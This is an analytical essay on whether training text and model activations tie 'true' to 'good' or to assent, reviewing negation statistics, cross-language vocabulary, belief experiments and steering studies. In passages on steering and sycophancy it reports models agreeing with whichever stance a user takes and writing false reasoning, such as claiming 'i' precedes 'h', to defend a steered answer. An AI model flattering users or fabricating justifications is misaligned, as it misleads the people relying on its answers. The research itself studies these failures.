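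Quality filters and toxicity filters don't select training text for valence, although they might be expected to make it more positive. Quality filters keep documents that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia or published books. Toxicity filters remove insults, threats and obscenity, most of which is unpleasant, but they can also remove a cheerful obscene joke and keep a sober account of a famine.

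There may not be much toxic text to remove. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that a large proportion of documents from web crawls scored below 0.3 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. A low score means that a document is probably not abusive. Neutral text, such as a tax form, would also score low, so this finding does not establish that the web is positive.

The two kinds of filter can also work against each other. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones. Books help explain this, since they were the most toxic source in the Pile and also contained high-quality text. The researchers trained 28 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data. Removing low-quality documents improved the models' performance on most tasks but made them produce more toxic text. Removing toxic documents reduced toxic output but somewhat worsened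 performance elsewhere. A developer who applies both filters could therefore shift the tone of the corpus in either direction, depending on the thresholds.

Filters also have side effects that have little to do with tone. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that blocking pornography also removes text by or about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. According to the paper, few studies have examined how toxicity filters affect models. A developer could measure how each filter changes positivity by having people rate random samples of sentences from before and after filtering. The ratings would also show whether the bias in a model's training text is larger or smaller than the one Dodds and colleagues found in ordinary language.

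### A skew in single words

Positivity bias could make a model's continuations of a neutral opening somewhat cheerful, because the model learns how common each word is. But a skew towards positive words doesn't by itself link pleasantness with truth, and these surveys couldn't have detected such a link. Participants rated single words, such as "laughter" and "terrorist", without seeing them in sentences, so "terrorist" has the same score (1.30) whether it appears in an accurate report of an attack or an invented one.

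## Whether praise goes with affirmation and blame with denial

Researchers can use online reviews to test whether writers praise in affirmative sentences and blame in negated ones, because reviews contain whole sentences and a rating that separately shows what the writer thought. In *On the negativity of negation*, Potts (2010) studied large collections of informal text with this kind of information and concluded that negation is "persistently negative". Reviewers use words such as "not" and "never" more often when they dislike something, even though these words can deny a fault as easily as a merit.

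Potts attributes the pattern to the contexts in which people use negation, including what their listeners expect. People rarely say a film was not good unless somebody might have thought it was. A denial can also convey more than its literal content. A film that is "not good" could be average, but *On being negative* (Taboada, Trnavac and Goddard, 2017) reports that Potts found "good" often in mildly positive film reviews and "not good" more often in very negative ones. His collection contained 317 million words, and 73% of the reviews were positive.

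Giora (2006), in *Anything negatives can do*, uses natural and experimental data to argue that negation and affirmation work similarly in conversation. This is compatible with Potts's finding, since people who can do the same things with both could still use negation more often to complain.

### How often reviewers negate good and bad words

Potts's lecture slides, *Dependency parses for NLU*, give counts for four words in film reviews, inside and outside the scope of a negation. The slope describes how a word's frequency changes with the reviewer's rating around the middle of a ten-point scale. A positive slope means the word is more common in favourable reviews.

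| Word | Uses outside negation | Uses inside negation | Share inside negation | Slope outside | Slope inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 732,963 | 169,772 | 19% | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| excellent | 136,404 | 10,393 | 7% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| bad | 254,146 | 113,865 | 31% | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| terrible | 45,470 | 9,936 | 18% | −0.28 | −0.25 |

Reviewers negate "good" more often than "bad", but only because they use "good" so much more. They negate a far larger share of their uses of "bad". Positive words therefore go with affirmation in these reviews, though weakly. The correlation between choosing the positive word and not negating the chosen word, calculated from the counts, is 0.13 for "good" and "bad", and 0.16 for "excellent" and "terrible".

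Even this may be partly an effect of how negated words are counted. Potts's slides describe an approximation that treats every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark as negated. This rule counts "terrible" as negated in "I didn't enjoy this terrible film", although the reviewer thinks the film is terrible. Such sentences would be most common in hostile reviews, which contain many negations and harsh words. They would help explain why "terrible" indicates a bad review almost as strongly inside negation as outside it.

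The choice of word affects the slope more than negation does. Negation changes each slope by at most 0.07, while the slopes for "excellent" and "terrible" differ by 0.50.

### Positive words in negative reviews

Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, compared ten sets of English reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, five kinds of Amazon product, and scientific papers under peer review. From most sets they sampled 5,000 favourable and 5,000 unfavourable reviews. They counted positive and negative words using two sentiment dictionaries, Vader and LIWC.

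Unfavourable reviews also contained more positive words than negative ones, and the difference was statistically significant in every set except one, which consisted of short snippets from film reviews. Aithal and Tan considered two explanations. Dissatisfied reviewers may still find something to praise, or they may complain by negating positive words, as in "not clean".

Unfavourable reviews contained more negations in all ten sets, and almost twice as many in the restaurant, hotel and peer reviews. A negation directly before a positive word was more common in unfavourable reviews than any other pairing of negation with a positive or negative word. In unfavourable peer reviews, it was about 20 times as common as a negation directly before a negative word.

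But this pairing accounts for only 11.3% of the positive words in unfavourable reviews. Restaurant reviewers, for example, used 0.389 positive words per sentence, of which 0.033 came directly after a negation. Most negations were not next to an evaluative word, as in the complaint "I will not return."

To capture such cases, Aithal and Tan trained classifiers on whole reviews from eight of the sets, then used them to label individual sentences as positive or negative. The classifiers were 94% to 98% accurate on whole reviews.

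| Sentences | Share that the classifiers labelled negative |
|---|---|
| All sentences in unfavourable reviews | 73.1% |
| Sentences with a positive word in unfavourable reviews | 65.1% |
| Sentences with a negation in unfavourable reviews | 88.6% |
| Sentences with a negation in favourable reviews | 44.7% |

Negation therefore goes with blame in unfavourable reviews, but more than half of the negated sentences in favourable reviews are not negative. A reader would learn less about the writer's opinion from seeing "not" in a sentence than from knowing the rating.

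A negative sentence can contain a positive word that nobody has negated, as in "I was excited to try this place and was so disappointed", one of Aithal and Tan's examples. So the 65.1% doesn't establish their conclusion that writers negate most positive words in some way. Sentences with a positive word were less often negative than the average sentence in the same reviews, so the positive words still indicate some approval.

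The classifiers may also exaggerate the link. They were trained on whole reviews, in which negation is more common when the reviewer is unhappy, so they could have learned to treat "not" itself as a sign of dislike. They might label a harmless sentence such as "The waiter did not rush us" as negative. Aithal and Tan adjusted for the classifiers' error rates and found similar trends, but they had measured those rates on whole reviews. Human ratings of a sample of sentences would be a better check.

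The percentages, taken at face value, allow a rough estimate of the size of the association. Suppose that favourable and unfavourable reviews contribute equal numbers of sentences, that 10% of sentences in favourable reviews and 20% in unfavourable ones contain a negation, and that 15% of sentences in favourable reviews express a negative evaluation. These figures are invented, apart from the near doubling of negation. Then 74% of negated sentences express a negative evaluation, compared with 39% of affirmative ones, and the correlation between negation and negative evaluation is about 0.25.

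Under the same assumptions, three-quarters of the negative sentences contain no negation, as in "The parking is awful". Complaints are likely to be mostly affirmative well beyond reviews too, since Taboada and colleagues cite research that found affirmative clauses about ten times as common as negated ones across a wide range of texts.

### Dictionaries that count "true" as a positive word

Part of the association is built into the dictionaries. Vader lists "true", "sure", "clear" and "convincing" as positive words, so Aithal and Tan counted "not true" and "not sure" as negated positive words. These words were among the most often negated in unfavourable peer reviews. One reviewer wrote "But I'm not sure from reading the paper", which expresses doubt but not necessarily dislike. The twentyfold difference in peer reviews therefore partly measures how often reviewers express doubt.

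The LIWC dictionary also counts some words about assent and lying as emotion words. An extract in Potts (2014), *Sentiment analysis*, lists "accept" under positive emotion and "liar", "lied" and "lying" under anger. A researcher who used LIWC to test whether positive language goes with truth or assent would therefore find some association even if writers' feelings were unrelated to both.

Peer reviewers have a good reason to connect approval with truth, because they are supposed to object to unsupported claims. But they are approving or disapproving of the paper. A reviewer's own sentence, such as "The analysis is not convincing", can express disapproval, contain a negation and still be entirely accurate.

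There is less evidence about assent than about polarity. Aithal and Tan's list of negations includes "nope" and "uh-uh" but not "no", and they did not count "yes" or "I agree". Reviewers use phrases such as "not convinced" to withhold assent from claims they criticise. Whether people say "yes" more often to things they like is a separate question that would require data from conversations.

Words that emphasise truth sometimes go with blame. In comments on newspaper opinion articles and in online reviews, Taboada and colleagues saw that "actually", "exactly", "evidence" and "rational" tended to appear in negative contexts, as in "Is there any evidence that her server was actually hacked?" They noticed this while reading the texts and give no counts, but it fits Reuter and colleagues' finding that "truly" accompanies unfavourable adjectives at least as readily as favourable ones. This is probably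 because people mention truth and evidence when they disagree, and don't need to add "actually" to a claim that everyone accepts.

A writer can use a word for falsehood to praise something. One example in Potts's slides is "They said it would be horrible, but they were wrong: I loved it". Looking up the words in a dictionary would identify "horrible", "wrong" and "loved", but to understand the sentence, a reader must work out that "wrong" rejects the bad prediction.

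### Words for both fact and value

Like "right", the English words "sound" and "wrong" can describe both facts and values. A "sound" argument is valid and has true premises, while a "sound" investment is sensible. "Wrong" can mean incorrect, as with a sum, or immoral, as with a betrayal. If most languages used one word for "true" and "good", text in many languages would do little to help a model distinguish truth from goodness.

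CLICS, a database of vocabulary from many languages, links two meanings when one word has both. Its entry *Concept CORRECT (RIGHT)* and its entry for "true" give the following numbers of links.

| Meanings that share a word | Recorded links |
|---|---|
| correct and good | 107 |
| correct and true | 48 |
| true and certain | 30 |
| correct and yes | 18 |
| true and yes | 10 |
| true and good | 4 |

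Languages often use one word for "correct" and "good", or for "correct" and "true", but rarely for "true" and "good". The CLICS database lists Finnish *oikea*, Hungarian *igaz* and Welsh *cywir* as meaning both "true" and "correct". An earlier edition lists only three languages with one word for "true" and "good": Mansi, Chang and the Kubachi dialect of Dargwa. The Mansi word, *musxalɨ*, also means "correct".

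The numbers are not adjusted for how many word lists include each meaning or how closely the languages are related, so small differences mean little. But missing entries for "true" can't easily explain the lowest figure, because the database has enough entries for that meaning to link it with "correct" 48 times. The connection between truth and goodness in vocabulary seems to run mainly through "correct", which CLICS defines as "in accordance with expectations", since both an answer that matches the facts and decent conduct can meet expectations.

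Words for assent overlap more with words for fact than with words for value. "Yes" shares a word with "correct" 18 times and with "true" 10 times, while the earlier edition of CLICS has only three links between "yes" and "good". This is evidence that words for truth and assent overlap, but not that the overlap includes approval.

Languages also often use the same word for "bad" and "wrong", but they seldom use that word to refuse or deny. The CLICS database lists Irish *olc*, Polish *zły* and Czech *špatný* as words that can mean both "bad" and "wrong". It lists only two languages in which one word means both "wrong" and "no", and only two in which one word means both "wrong" and "to lie".

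### Whether people believe negative statements more readily

Experiments by the psychologist Benjamin Hilbig suggest that people believe unpleasant claims more readily than pleasant ones. The opposite tendency might have led people to link assent with pleasantness in their writing, even if dictionaries did not. As Jaffé and Greifeneder describe in *Less Than I Expected and oh so True?*, Hilbig gave people one of two versions of the same statistic, such as that vaccination reached 70% of people in the Dominican Republic or that 30% were not reached. People who read the negative version were more likely to judge it true. The effects in his 2009 experiments were medium to large, at 0.60 to 0.82 standard deviations.

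Jaffé and Greifeneder did not find this effect when they wrote new statements. They gave 182 students eight accurate statistics about the health, well-being and social security of women in German-speaking countries, worded either positively or negatively. Participants judged the positive versions true 56% of the time and the negative ones 50%.

The researchers suspected that expectations mattered, so they asked 81 other students to estimate the percentages. They lowered the figures in the negative statements until the bad things were rarer than people had expected, and changed the positive versions to match. A new group of 114 people judged the negative statements true 55% of the time and the positive ones 43%, so Hilbig's effect returned.

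In a final experiment with 234 people, Jaffé and Greifeneder set the figures above or below what people expected, separately for each wording:

| Wording | Figure lower than expected | Figure higher than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, such as "dissatisfied with their looks" | 57% judged true | 45% judged true |
| Positive, such as "satisfied with their looks" | 54% judged true | 55% judged true |

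They suggest that people like to believe good news. Learning that 31% of women are dissatisfied with their looks is good news to someone who expected 54%. This would be a real link between pleasantness and assent. But the bottom row counts against this explanation, because people who preferred good news should also have been more willing to believe that an unexpectedly large share of women were satisfied, and they were not.

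*Negative or Negated, Thus True?* (2021) separated unpleasant content from grammatical negation in five studies. Both made statements seem truer, but negation had the more stable effect, apparently because a negated statement can be true in more ways. "The car is not red", for example, is true of a car of any other colour.

This may help to explain the conflicting results. The word "not" appears in the negative version of Hilbig's vaccination example, but in the positive version of one of Jaffé and Greifeneder's examples, "70% of German-speaking women do not text while driving a car". If negation makes a claim more believable, it would favour Hilbig's negative version and Jaffé and Greifeneder's positive one. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jaffé and Greifeneder reversed their own result by changing only the percentages.

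Positive language can also make people suspicious. Koch and Peter, cited by Jaffé and Greifeneder, found that people can associate positive wording in political messages with attempts to persuade them, and so trust the message and the politician less. A model trained on what such readers write might learn to associate praise with doubt.

Together, these experiments undermine the simple version of the mixing view. If blame often takes the form of a denial, and people find denials more believable, then belief becomes associated with blame. But the participants judged short statistics in a survey, and how often people agree with pleasant or unpleasant claims may be quite different in ordinary text.

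### From polarity to truth

A link between evaluation and polarity is not enough to support the mixing view, because a negated sentence can be true. "The room was not clean" may be an honest complaint, while "The room was spotless" may come from someone the hotel paid. Negated sentences also present their content as fact, just as affirmative ones do, so both blame and praise are asserted.

A simple formula shows how much of the association with polarity could carry over to truth. Suppose that approval and truth are related only through whether a sentence is affirmative. Then

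*r*(approval, truth) = *r*(approval, affirmation) × *r*(affirmation, truth)

If the first correlation on the right is 0.25, as in the rough estimate for reviews, and the second is 0.1, an invented figure, the result is 0.025. If affirmative and negated sentences are equally likely to be true, the result is zero, however strongly approval goes with affirmation. If writers mostly use negation to correct other people's mistakes, negated sentences could be true more often than affirmative ones, and approval would then be slightly associated with falsehood.

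A defender of the mixing view could answer that what matters is whether the writer accepts or rejects the idea inside the sentence. "The film is not bad" is an assertion, but its writer rejects the idea that the film is bad. In Potts's counts, "bad" occurs under negation more often than "good" does. If this reflects genuine denials, a model could learn that writers reject unpleasant ideas more often than pleasant ones. This would matter most in a model's early layers, where polarity outweighs truth.

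If praise goes with affirmation and blame with denial, that pattern would connect valence with what writers accept. It would connect valence with truth only if the writers were also right. Reviews are a poor place to look for a link with truth because they consist mostly of opinions, such as whether a film is bad. They also exist to evaluate things, so they probably tie polarity to approval more closely than manuals or encyclopedias do.

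### The missing measurement

No study seems to have checked a representative sample of claims from a pretraining corpus for truth and rated them for valence. Collections of fact-checked claims are a poor substitute, because fact-checkers choose prominent or disputed claims, which may be unusually alarming.

Researchers could start by randomly sampling sentences from each kind of source in a corpus, including news, advertising, forums and reference works. They would keep the claims they can check and count the ones they leave out. "The soup was delicious" expresses approval, but nobody can look up whether it is true. If most approving sentences are of this kind, a model has few chances to learn a direct link between approval and truth from the text.

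One group would check the claims against reliable records. A second group, without seeing the results, would rate how pleasant each sentence is, whether the writer approves of what it describes, and how morally good any conduct it describes is. The second group would also mark whether the sentence is negated and whether the writer accepts the claim or only quotes it. Separate groups would prevent a rater's feelings about a claim from influencing the judgment of its truth.

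The main result would be the share of true claims that are pleasant minus the share of false claims that are pleasant, because this difference tilts a truth probe towards valence. Researchers would calculate it for the whole sample, then within each kind of source, and then separately for affirmative and negated sentences. If the difference disappeared within sources, it would come from the mixture of sources, such as cheerful advertisements and sober reference works. If it disappeared when affirmative and negated sentences were analysed separately, the link between blame and denial would explain it.

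To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly (2.8/*r*)² independent claims, and claims from the same document are not independent. A correlation of 0.22 would require about 160 independent claims, and one of 0.05 about 3,100. But if only 5% of claims were false, 3,100 claims would include about 155 falsehoods, so researchers would do better to sample more heavily from unreliable sources and weight the results to match the corpus.

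A language model could label far more text than people could. But if it tended to rate pleasant claims as true, its labels would contain the association the researchers were trying to measure. They would first have to test the model on claims they already knew to be pleasant but false or unpleasant but true.

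## Whether models place "good" and "true" on one axis

Lu and colleagues derived their shared axis for truth and goodness from a model's opinions, then found that the model's factual judgments also varied along it. They named it the valence-assent axis. This name is more cautious than their claim that the axis encodes "what is true", because a model can assent to a falsehood.

### From opinions to facts

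Lu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers. They gave it 175 statements of opinion on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked for its view in two formats. It answered A for support or B for opposition in one format, and gave a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support) in the other.

They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answered. They then applied principal component analysis to the activations for 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most (the first principal component), then further directions at right angles to it.

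At layer 28, the first component, which Lu and colleagues call the judgment axis, explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated with the model's decision at 0.892. No other component's correlation was above 0.3. They chose this layer because the components from the two answer formats were most alike there, with a similarity of 0.761. It isn't surprising that the choice dominates at this position, because the model is about to give one of two answers, and its internal state probably varies most with which one.

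They then derived two more axes in the same way. For valence, the model classified single words as "Positive" or "Negative". For truth, it judged 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", as "right" or "wrong". The activations' positions on each new axis correlated with their positions on the judgment axis, at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the statements about letters. In a further test with 1,000 sums, half of them wrong, the correlation was 0.988.

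### What steering changed

Pushing the model's activations towards support made it rate news headlines as more positive, whether it answered with letters or numbers. When it had to choose between two words with only a row of Xs as context, the same push made it favour the pleasant word. The push had no clear effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

The push also changed answers about facts, even when the model reasoned before answering. Lu and colleagues gave the model 30 pairs of words and asked whether one word in each pair came before the other alphabetically. When they pushed the model away from the correct answer, it made more mistakes and usually wrote reasoning that supported the wrong answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house", it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about frogs and toads, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no"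 and their shared classification when pushed towards "yes".

In a more open task, the model had to "critically evaluate" 30 debatable statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth". Both its reasoning and its conclusions shifted in the direction of the push. An AI judge rated 66.7% of its arguments as sound at the strongest push towards opposition and 36.7% at the strongest push towards support. The gap may exist because the statements included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which are harder to support with sound arguments.

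Lu and colleagues found similar effects in eight instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They excluded four from the alphabet steering test because those models answered fewer than 80% of its questions correctly without steering. Where they could test it, the bending of the reasoning did not decrease with model size.

The steering results are good evidence that the axis influences several kinds of verdict, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. Steering towards "right" improves the model's performance on true statements and worsens it on false ones, as we would expect if it simply made the model more likely to accept any statement.

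### Why the correlations overstate the overlap

Positions on two quite different axes can correlate as strongly as 0.964 or 0.995 when the activations form two separate groups, so these correlations don't show that the axes are nearly identical.

Suppose that activations before "right" and "wrong" form two tight groups, at +10 and −10 along axis *a*. Axis *b* has a cosine of 0.5 with *a*, so it lies 60 degrees away, and the groups fall at +5 and −5 along it. Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The correlation between positions on the two axes is

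*r* = (10 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.25) / √((10² + 0.25) × (5² + 0.25)) ≈ 0.996

The correlation is high because both axes separate the same two groups. Even with a cosine of only 0.1, it would be about 0.90.

The letter task closely resembles this example, since the model had two possible answers and the truth axis is the direction along which its activations varied most. If *c* is the cosine between the truth axis and the judgment axis, and λ is the variance along the truth axis, then

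*r*² = *c*²λ / (*c*²λ + other variance along the judgment axis)

A correlation of 0.995 therefore means that about 99% of the variation along the judgment axis *in this task* came from the part it shares with the truth axis. That part can be small if the activations hardly vary in other ways, as one would expect when the prompts differ only in two letters.

Lu and colleagues also compared the axes directly, by correlating the numbers that define them. This is nearly the same as taking the cosine when those numbers average about zero. The results, which they give in their supplement, are much lower:

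| Model | Judgment axis from the other answer format | Valence axis | Truth axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.748 | 0.617 | 0.804 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.743 | 0.327 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.755 | 0.555 | 0.382 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.703 | 0.677 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.761 | 0.556 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.731 | 0.473 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.779 | 0.595 | 0.606 |

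In Qwen2.5-14B, the truth axis lies about 50 degrees from the model's judgment axis, and the valence axis lies about 56 degrees from it. Both angles are much too large for the "near-perfect alignment" that Lu and colleagues describe.

The overlap is still substantial, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. The first column gives a realistic ceiling, because even the same opinions produce somewhat different axes when the model answers with numbers instead of letters. That ceiling averages 0.76, and the truth axes average 0.58. The models therefore seem to use something in common when they judge opinions and letters, but also much that is specific to each task.

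The table also doesn't compare valence with truth, the comparison that matters most for the mixing view. Lu and colleagues compared each of them with the judgment axis, but two axes that lie 56 and 50 degrees from a third could be anywhere from 6 to 106 degrees apart. Valence and truth could therefore share the same component with the judgment axis, or the judgment axis could combine one component related to valence with another related to truth.

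### Truth, assent or the answer word

The prompts make it hard to tell what the axes have in common. Each activation comes from the position where the model is about to answer, and the factual answers are "right" and "wrong", which are also evaluative words. The pairs of valenced words include "correct" and "incorrect". An axis for acceptance and rejection could therefore match both the valence task and the truth task, even if the model represented the pleasantness of a word and the truth of a statement separately.

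Steering along the same axis shifted answers given as A or B, as M or N, and as numbers, so the answer words alone can't explain the results. A and M stood for the favourable answer and came first in their prompts, so a preference for the first option could explain part of the effect. But the number prompts mentioned 9, the most favourable number, last.

Assent describes the judgment axis better than truth does. Lu and colleagues tested how well positions along the axis predicted a model's own answers to questions about letters, and how well they predicted the correct answers, with 0.5 as chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the score was 0.999 for the model's answers and 0.719 for the correct ones. In Gemma-2-9B, which answered only 51% of the questions correctly, the scores were 1.000 and 0.706. They conclude that the axis mainly reflects a model's internal confidence, not external correctness.

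The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, doesn't fit this conclusion. It got 78% of the questions right, and its axis predicted the facts at 0.999 but the model's own answers at only 0.938. At the layer examined, the axis contained accurate information that some of the final answers did not reflect, which would not happen if it only recorded the coming answer. Perhaps the axis carries an early inclination to accept a statement, which later layers can still override. The letter task can't show whether the axis tracks this inclination or the facts, because the two will nearly always match when a capable model judges such simple statements.

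Lu and colleagues partly share the assent reading, describing the axis in their discussion as a control signal for whether a model endorses a proposition, not a general regulator of factual answers. They predict that it should have little influence on questions such as "3 + 8 = ?", which require no stance. If steering left such answers unchanged, that would be strong evidence against the idea that the axis stores what the model takes to be true.

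Other experiments show that steering a model's tendency to agree can change its factual answers, even when the steering doesn't target facts. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, or "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". On seven topics, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took. Buchan then subtracted the model's average activation before it agreed from its average before it disagreed, and steered the model with the result. This reduced agreement on those seven topics by 89%. It also reduced agreement with correct statements of well-established fact, which had started at a similar level, by 14%.

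The model had become less likely to affirm that the Earth is round, although the procedure gave it no reason to doubt this. An axis that changes factual verdicts may therefore be an axis for agreement. The difference between 89% and 14% also shows that a general push against agreement has much less effect on factual verdicts than on questions where the model has no firm view.

Reversing the question would help to separate truth from agreement. If a push makes a model more confident that an answer is correct, the model should answer "yes" more often to "Is it correct?" and less often to "Is it incorrect?" If the push makes the model more inclined to agree, it should answer "yes" more often to both.

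Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used this control in Qwen3-8B. They built their axis from conversations in which a model edited paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. The axis is the model's activations after it satisfied the rule minus those before, taken from the first paragraph after it had worked out the rule. Steering towards the high end made the model say "yes" more often when asked whether its unfinished solution to a competition mathematics problem would be correct, and less often when they reversed the question. The axis therefore tracks something like confidence in success, not the word "yes".

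The work of Jiang and colleagues also offers some support for the mixing view. They trained copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. After training, the chosen word had the highest reading on the axis among the options 36% of the time, up from 21%. When told to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, these models wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high confidence. The preference for a word had apparently raised their confidence about unrelated work. But the reading did not rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's message, so the axis seems to track whether the model is doing well by its own standards rather than how much it prefers a word.

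### A valence axis without a question

Researchers can also look for valence without asking the model for a judgment. For *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a short story for each of nine emotion categories, had a language model paraphrase each one 50 times, and averaged the activations for each category. The first principal component of the nine averages separated positive from negative film reviews with a score of 0.832 in Qwen3-4B, although they had used no reviews to build it. The model had only read stories, so this axis can't depend on words such as "right" or on a choice the model was about to make.

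Such an axis proved easier to read than to steer with. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports that adding it to the activations could steer Llama and Mistral models, but not Qwen or Gemma models. Lu and colleagues did steer Qwen and Gemma models with their judgment axis. If the judgment axis were simply valence, both axes should work on those models. The two studies used different model versions and layers, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the judgment axis has more to do with giving verdicts than with the pleasantness of what the model reads.

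### Evidence that endorsement and truth separate

Because many false statements were once widely believed, researchers can vary endorsement while holding truth fixed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five invented characters typical of their times. For each one, they collected false statements the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on related topics that the person would have rejected.

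They placed each statement in the user's message and read the activation at its last token, before any answer. A probe for endorsement separated falsehoods the person would have accepted from those the person would have rejected with 95.2% accuracy. Its cosine with a truth probe was −0.003, no larger than expected for two random directions. The truth probe's average score was −1.10 for the accepted falsehoods and −0.97 for the rejected ones, compared with +0.41 for true statements the person would have accepted. If endorsement and truth shared an axis, the accepted falsehoods should have scored closer to the truths than the rejected ones did.

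The endorsement probe may partly detect the kind of claim, because the accepted falsehoods include superseded scientific theories while the rejected ones include invented historical events. The probe also concerns what Darwin would have accepted, not what the model accepts. A model could separate other people's beliefs from truth and still mix truth with its own approval.

In role-play, a model can assert a claim fluently while the claim's truth-probe score hardly changes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer as each character, and it gave in-character answers to 98.4% of questions about its identity. The truth-probe score of the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When the researchers had the model assert one of these beliefs and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts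 disagree", it stood by the belief 14.2% of the time. The character's beliefs did have some effect on the scores, because role-play lowered the scores of false statements in general but lowered them less for those the character would have believed.

Another result from the same study suggests that moral and factual claims have something in common. Sturgeon and colleagues generated matched pairs of statements about facts and morals, for example that torturing animals for entertainment is morally wrong and that it is morally acceptable. They report that truth probes separated the accepted statements from the rejected ones with scores of 0.96 to 0.99. A probe that tracked pleasantness would probably have ranked this pair the wrong way round, because "wrong" is a less pleasant word than "acceptable". The result fits Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes transfer between facts and conduct.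 The common feature may be that the model accepts the claim, whether the claim praises something or condemns it.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for praise and agreement were nearly at right angles. When they removed the praise directions from the activations, they could still detect agreement equally well, both with users who were right and with users who were wrong. Steering was also fairly selective. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 39 percentage points on average across layers, and the rate of the more affected kind of agreement by 8. In Qwen3-30B, the changes were 9 points and less than half a point.

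In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, removing the direction for agreeing with a correct user also made it harder to detect agreement with a mistaken one. The two kinds of agreement became independent in the middle layers, and their directions moved moderately closer together again from layer 30 onward. The model may start with a general signal of agreement, then compute whether the claim is true, and finally prepare similar answers in both cases.

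It may also explain why Buchan's steering affected true and false claims alike. Buchan steered at layer 8 of a 32-layer model, where a general agreement signal could still dominate, even though the activations for the two kinds of agreement already varied along largely different directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues obtained selective effects in Qwen3-30B only from about layer 20. The models differ, so their layers are only loosely comparable.

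Neither study cleanly measures how a model represents truth before it answers, because Vennemeyer and colleagues' texts already contained a reply and Buchan's prompts asked for "YES or NO". Of the experiments on separation, the one with historical beliefs comes closest, because the model had read a statement but had not been told to judge it.

### What goes into a "yes"

A model's "yes", which researchers often treat as its judgment, can also reflect a preference for the word itself, for the option printed first or last, or for affirming whatever the question asks. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

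The basic step is to ask the same question in opposite ways. Suppose that a model says "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether it opposes the same action. It has favoured the action 90% of the time in the first wording and 40% in the second. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are these two shares, then

stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 = 0.3

bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋ = 0.5

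A consistent model would have a bias of zero. In this example, the model slightly favours the action but is strongly drawn to "yes".

Reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no" shows how much of the bias comes from position. Huang replaced the answers with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant "yes", to separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for cases where a model still prefers whichever label stands for the affirmative answer, whether the question is about approving or opposing.

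The models differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had an overall bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 was bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 was bias towards the option printed last. Its verdict attachment was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no reasoning, had an overall bias of only −0.08 but a verdict attachment of +0.42, the largest of any model. On an ordinary test with reversed questions, it would have appeared to be one of the least biased models.

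Huang examined models' answers rather than their activations, so these results don't locate an axis. But they show that a model's tendency to agree can vary separately from its moral stance, which reveals a weakness in Lu and colleagues' prompts. In those prompts, A always meant support and "right" always meant that the statement was correct. An axis derived from such answers could combine the model's moral stance, a preference for certain words and a tendency to agree. Asking for numbers removes those words, but a high number still means support for the statement as worded, so a tendency to agree could still affect the answers.

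The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model had almost no preference between the options, and almost disappeared where its preference was strong. Buchan's steering showed the same contrast. This is another reason to test truth with facts that the model reliably gets right.

Huang also measured stance without offering answer choices. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and a second model classified each one. Two judge models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both classified. The stances also correlated with ratings on numerical scales, with a median correlation of 0.87 across model settings.

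### Statements that would decide the question

No study seems to have combined all of these controls for truth and goodness. The basic materials would be true and false statements in which pleasantness and polarity vary independently of truth, as in this set:

| Tone and form | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, affirmative | Vaccination wiped out smallpox. | Vaccination wiped out malaria. |
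| Unpleasant, affirmative | Malaria still kills children. | Smallpox still kills children. |
| Pleasant, negated | Smallpox does not kill children today. | Malaria does not kill children today. |
| Unpleasant, negated | Vaccination has not wiped out malaria. | Vaccination has not wiped out smallpox. |

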